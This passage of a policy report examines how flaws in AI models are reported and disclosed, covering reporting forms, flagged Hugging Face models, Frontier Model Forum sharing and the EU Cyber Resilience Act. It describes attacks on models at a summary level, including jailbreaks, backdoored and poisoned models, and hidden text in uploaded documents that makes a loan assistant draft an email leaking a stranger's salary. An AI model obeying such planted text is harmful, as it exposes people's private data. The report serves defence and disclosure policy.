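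The same difficulty affects the fix. Suppose more training cuts the success rate to 0.5%. An attacker who sends 1,000 documents can still expect about five successes, so the developer has reduced the flaw without removing it. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5%, the developer would need to see about 600 attacks in a row fail. In step 4, a software maker can tell customers that installing version 2.1 removes the flaw, but a model developer may only be able to say that the attack now works less often.

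Longpre and colleagues point out that once a developer has changed a model, an outsider may be unable to reproduce a problem, which makes it hard to keep a public record of who was exposed to it and when.

Some attacks work on many companies' models. Whoever finds one has to notify each developer separately, because developers who receive a report don't normally pass it on.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

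*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors, described AI flaw reporting as not interoperable, meaning that reporting systems can't easily exchange reports, and proposed a broad definition of a flaw. FLARE-AI builds on both points. It defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed or meant harm.

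For the 2026 study, the researchers compared 12 prominent reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms differed widely:

| Reporting system | What people can report | Required questions | Questions in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 |
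| Google's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | All incidents in any system | 15 | 53 |

Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name. Developers also need other details, such as the version and whether the reporter used a website, an API or another company's product, but most systems left these to free-text answers or didn't ask for them. Only CERT's and Google's forms asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first. Only the AI Incident Database included advice on reporting AI-generated images of child sexual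 abuse, where even sending the evidence may be a crime.

Eight of the 12 provided for some coordination with other organisations. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Developers may still be sharing reports, because some have an agreement to exchange them confidentially, and a survey of public forms would find little evidence of such exchanges.

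Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce the repetition. The reporter answers at least six questions, and the tool turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can then send the file to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. The tool doesn't store reports by default, so it doesn't create a central collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

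This should help a researcher who has found a jailbreak that works on five companies' models. It helps the bank less because the recipients don't include deployers, so someone still has to turn the report into a warning for them. The researchers leave to future work flaws that spread through fine-tuning or APIs, and they haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

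### Whether a public warning is enough

Hugging Face already publishes warnings about some of the models it hosts, so researchers can study what happens after a warning appears. In their October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues examined 16,977 models that a security database connected to Hugging Face had flagged by January 2026. Many had files in a format that can run hidden code on the user's computer as soon as a program loads the model. Others had built-in backdoors or could run unsafe operations while in use.

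The researchers searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for the models' exact names. They also used Hugging Face's records to find applications whose code mentioned the flagged models, and other models fine-tuned from them.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Number of flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
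| GitHub projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivative models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 applications. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which used a safer file format. The database had not scanned most of the 24, so someone who downloaded one might have seen no warning.

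A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone is in danger. The most frequently mentioned model was one Hugging Face made for automated testing, and a program may name a model without ever loading it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore traced each model's name in 1,156 Python files, excluding test files, to the point where the program used it. None of the recurring patterns they found included a check of the model's identity or integrity. In five common software frameworks, they identified 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its vulnerability. Of these, 553 had no effective safeguard, in some cases because the programmer had switched one off. Attackers may not be able to exploit all 553, since that depends on the file and on how the program runs.

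The results show that flagged models remain in use, but not how much the warnings helped. The study is a snapshot, so it can't show whether programmers added a model before or after the database flagged it, or whether they saw the warning. Nearly 78% of the flagged models appeared in no GitHub project, but without a comparison group, the study can't show whether this was because of the warnings or because most models on Hugging Face attract few users anyway. Actual use is probably higher than these figures, because a search for exact names misses models that a program loads from a settings file.

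Part of the most likely explanation is that the warning stays on the model's page, which nobody sees when a program downloads the model automatically. Tools exist to warn programmers about vulnerable components in ordinary software, but Nguyen and colleagues found none that alerts a programmer when a program loads a model known to be vulnerable. They propose machine-readable vulnerability records for models, which would carry over to a model's derivatives and the products built on it. Such alerts wouldn't persuade everyone, since programmers keep using familiar and convenient software components even when those have known vulnerabilities.

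A developer that sells access through an API can warn its users more easily than Hugging Face can. It has an account and usually an email address for every direct customer, and it knows which models each one has used. It could warn the maker of the loan assistant the same day, while Hugging Face has no way to warn someone who copied a model two years ago.

### What frontier developers share with one another

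The confidentiality agreement that could have escaped the survey belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about frontier AI risks, and the pilot covers six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
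- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break in
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and details of security vulnerabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at the companies but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell what share of their findings the companies pass on.

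The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement from formal reporting:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event that meets a set threshold |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority |
| Why | To learn and prevent harm | To give the authority oversight |
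| Obligation | Voluntary | Usually a legal duty |

The distinction is useful, because a company may share less with its rivals if doing so can lead to an investigation. The Forum also uses it to argue that most near misses belong in voluntary channels, since too many minor reports could make the serious ones harder to notice. This argument is less convincing, because people don't volunteer information that they consider unimportant, and OpenAI's staff didn't grasp the warning signs they saw in May 2026. The Forum's members would also have to file the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow.

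Deployers receive nothing directly from the arrangement, as far as the Frontier Model Forum's documents show. The Forum lists what members may use shared information for, including safeguards, model tests, safety research and repairs to their own systems. The list does not include warning customers. So if Google told Anthropic about a jailbreak that also worked on Claude, Anthropic could use the information to strengthen Claude's safeguards. It is less clear whether Anthropic could tell the maker of the loan assistant what Google had found, though it could presumably warn customers about anything it then confirmed in its own tests.

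Deployers benefit indirectly when the safeguards improve. The Forum also plans to admit other frontier companies, open channels to governments and "relevant stakeholders", and distribute safety tools more widely. Those stakeholders could include banks and hospitals, but the Forum hasn't said who they are.

### A wider sharing centre

Many security specialists want information shared more widely than among developers alone. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked possible projects. They ranked better sharing of information and incident reports second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. This project would build dedicated, trusted systems for passing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons between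 AI labs, the rest of industry and government.

Unlike the Forum's pilot, a sharing centre that admitted deployers could send them short warnings without revealing which developer had reported a flaw, and could combine deployers' reports. For example, three banks that each saw one strange email from their assistants might learn that they all used the same model. The centre could also carry out GovAI's recommendation to share the lessons of incidents.

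Size would be the main problem. Six companies can trust one another with a working jailbreak, but a centre with 5,000 members should assume that anything it sends to all of them will leak. The centre would probably need at least two levels, sending technical details to those who can repair a model and practical instructions to everyone else.

### The EU's duty to inform users

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required companies to warn the users of some AI products directly. The law covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide from the country's cyber security centre, confirms that the reporting duties in Article 14 began on that date. Most of the law's other requirements start in December 2027.

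Article 14 applies when a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The manufacturer must then:

- send an early warning to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours
- send a fuller notice within 72 hours
- send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, or, for an incident, within a month of the fuller notice
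- inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users, along with any steps they can take to protect themselves

The duty to inform users has no fixed deadline, but if the manufacturer doesn't tell them in good time, the response team may do so. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that manufacturers should inform affected users according to the risk, not necessarily through a public announcement. It adds that the 24-hour warning doesn't require a complete analysis. This addresses one of the Frontier Model Forum's worries, that tight deadlines force companies to guess at causes before investigating.

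The law concerns security, so it wouldn't cover a model that flatters users or misreads CVs. It could cover the hidden text that makes the loan assistant draft an email containing a stranger's salary, even if a clerk stops the email. Even then, an attacker would already be exploiting a vulnerability, and the definition of a severe incident includes events "capable of" compromising sensitive data.

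Whether the law covers a particular AI product depends largely on where the software runs:

| Product | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A loan assistant that the bank's staff use only through a web browser | Generally no |
| The same assistant as a program installed on the bank's computers | Yes, including any remote processing that the software company designed and the program needs |
| A model that the installed program reaches through another company's API | Probably not, if the model's developer designed it independently |
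| A developer's own chatbot app for phones | Yes, and probably also the model behind it |
| A free open-weight model | Usually no, if it counts as free and open-source software and the developer doesn't make money from it |

The first two rows follow the European Commission's July guidance, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises it. The row on APIs relies on the law's preamble, which excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The guidance isn't binding, and the Commission may later explain how the law fits with the AI Act, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

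If this reading is right, the results are odd. When attackers exploit a flaw in a model, the developer may have to warn people who use its phone app, but not the software company that reaches the same model through an API. If the bank had installed the assistant, the software company would itself have to warn the bank, but only once the software company knew about the attack.

From December 2027, manufacturers that find a vulnerability in a component they use will also have to report it to whoever maintains that component. This will help developers hear about flaws, but it won't require them to tell other companies that use the same component unless Article 14 also applies.

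### When to warn

A warning can help attackers as well as users. Suppose attackers use the hidden-text trick on two of a developer's 1,000 business customers each week. A public notice makes the trick better known, and attackers then try it on 20 customers a week. If 95% of customers respond to the notice by switching off document uploads, about one attack a week succeeds, down from two. If only half do, about ten succeed.

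More generally, if a notice multiplies the number of attacks by *k*, it reduces harm only when more than 1 − 1/*k* of customers protect themselves. With ten times as many attacks, that is 90% of them. If attackers already know the trick and the notice increases attacks by only a fifth, it is 17%. (This assumes that attackers choose customers at random and that switching off uploads works completely.)

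The calculation supports the EU's decision to require warnings once someone is exploiting a vulnerability, because by then secrecy does little to protect users. It also shows that publishing details of an unknown flaw before there is a fix is dangerous if many users never see a warning or don't act on it, which is why the supply-chain study matters for timing.

In exceptional cases, a national response team in the EU can delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries, for example while companies are still coordinating a fix. The Cyber Resilience Act has no matching exception to the manufacturer's duty to tell affected users, but it sets no fixed deadline for this, so the manufacturer has some flexibility.

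A developer can often reduce the danger by telling the bank only what to do, such as to stop accepting uploaded documents. But leaving out details may protect less with AI than with ordinary software. Many attacks on models are written in plain language, so a competent attacker who reads "hidden text in uploaded documents" may need only an afternoon to reconstruct the attack. A private notice to customers who can act on it is safer than a public one, although a developer with thousands of customers should expect the notice to leak.

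Waiting for a fix, as is usual with software, also works badly when a complete fix may never exist. It would be better to give every affected developer the full details and a deadline for reducing the attack's success rate. After the deadline, each would tell its customers how often the attack still works and which uses to avoid. The deadline matters most when several developers are involved, because otherwise the slowest could keep everyone else's customers uninformed. In 2025 OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute spent months finding and repairing weaknesses in safeguards, so a deadline of a few days would often be unrealistic.

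None of these reasons for delay applies to a fault that attackers can't use. For example, if a developer learns that its model misreads two-column CVs, it can tell everyone immediately, because the disclosure would at most lead some applicants to switch to one column.
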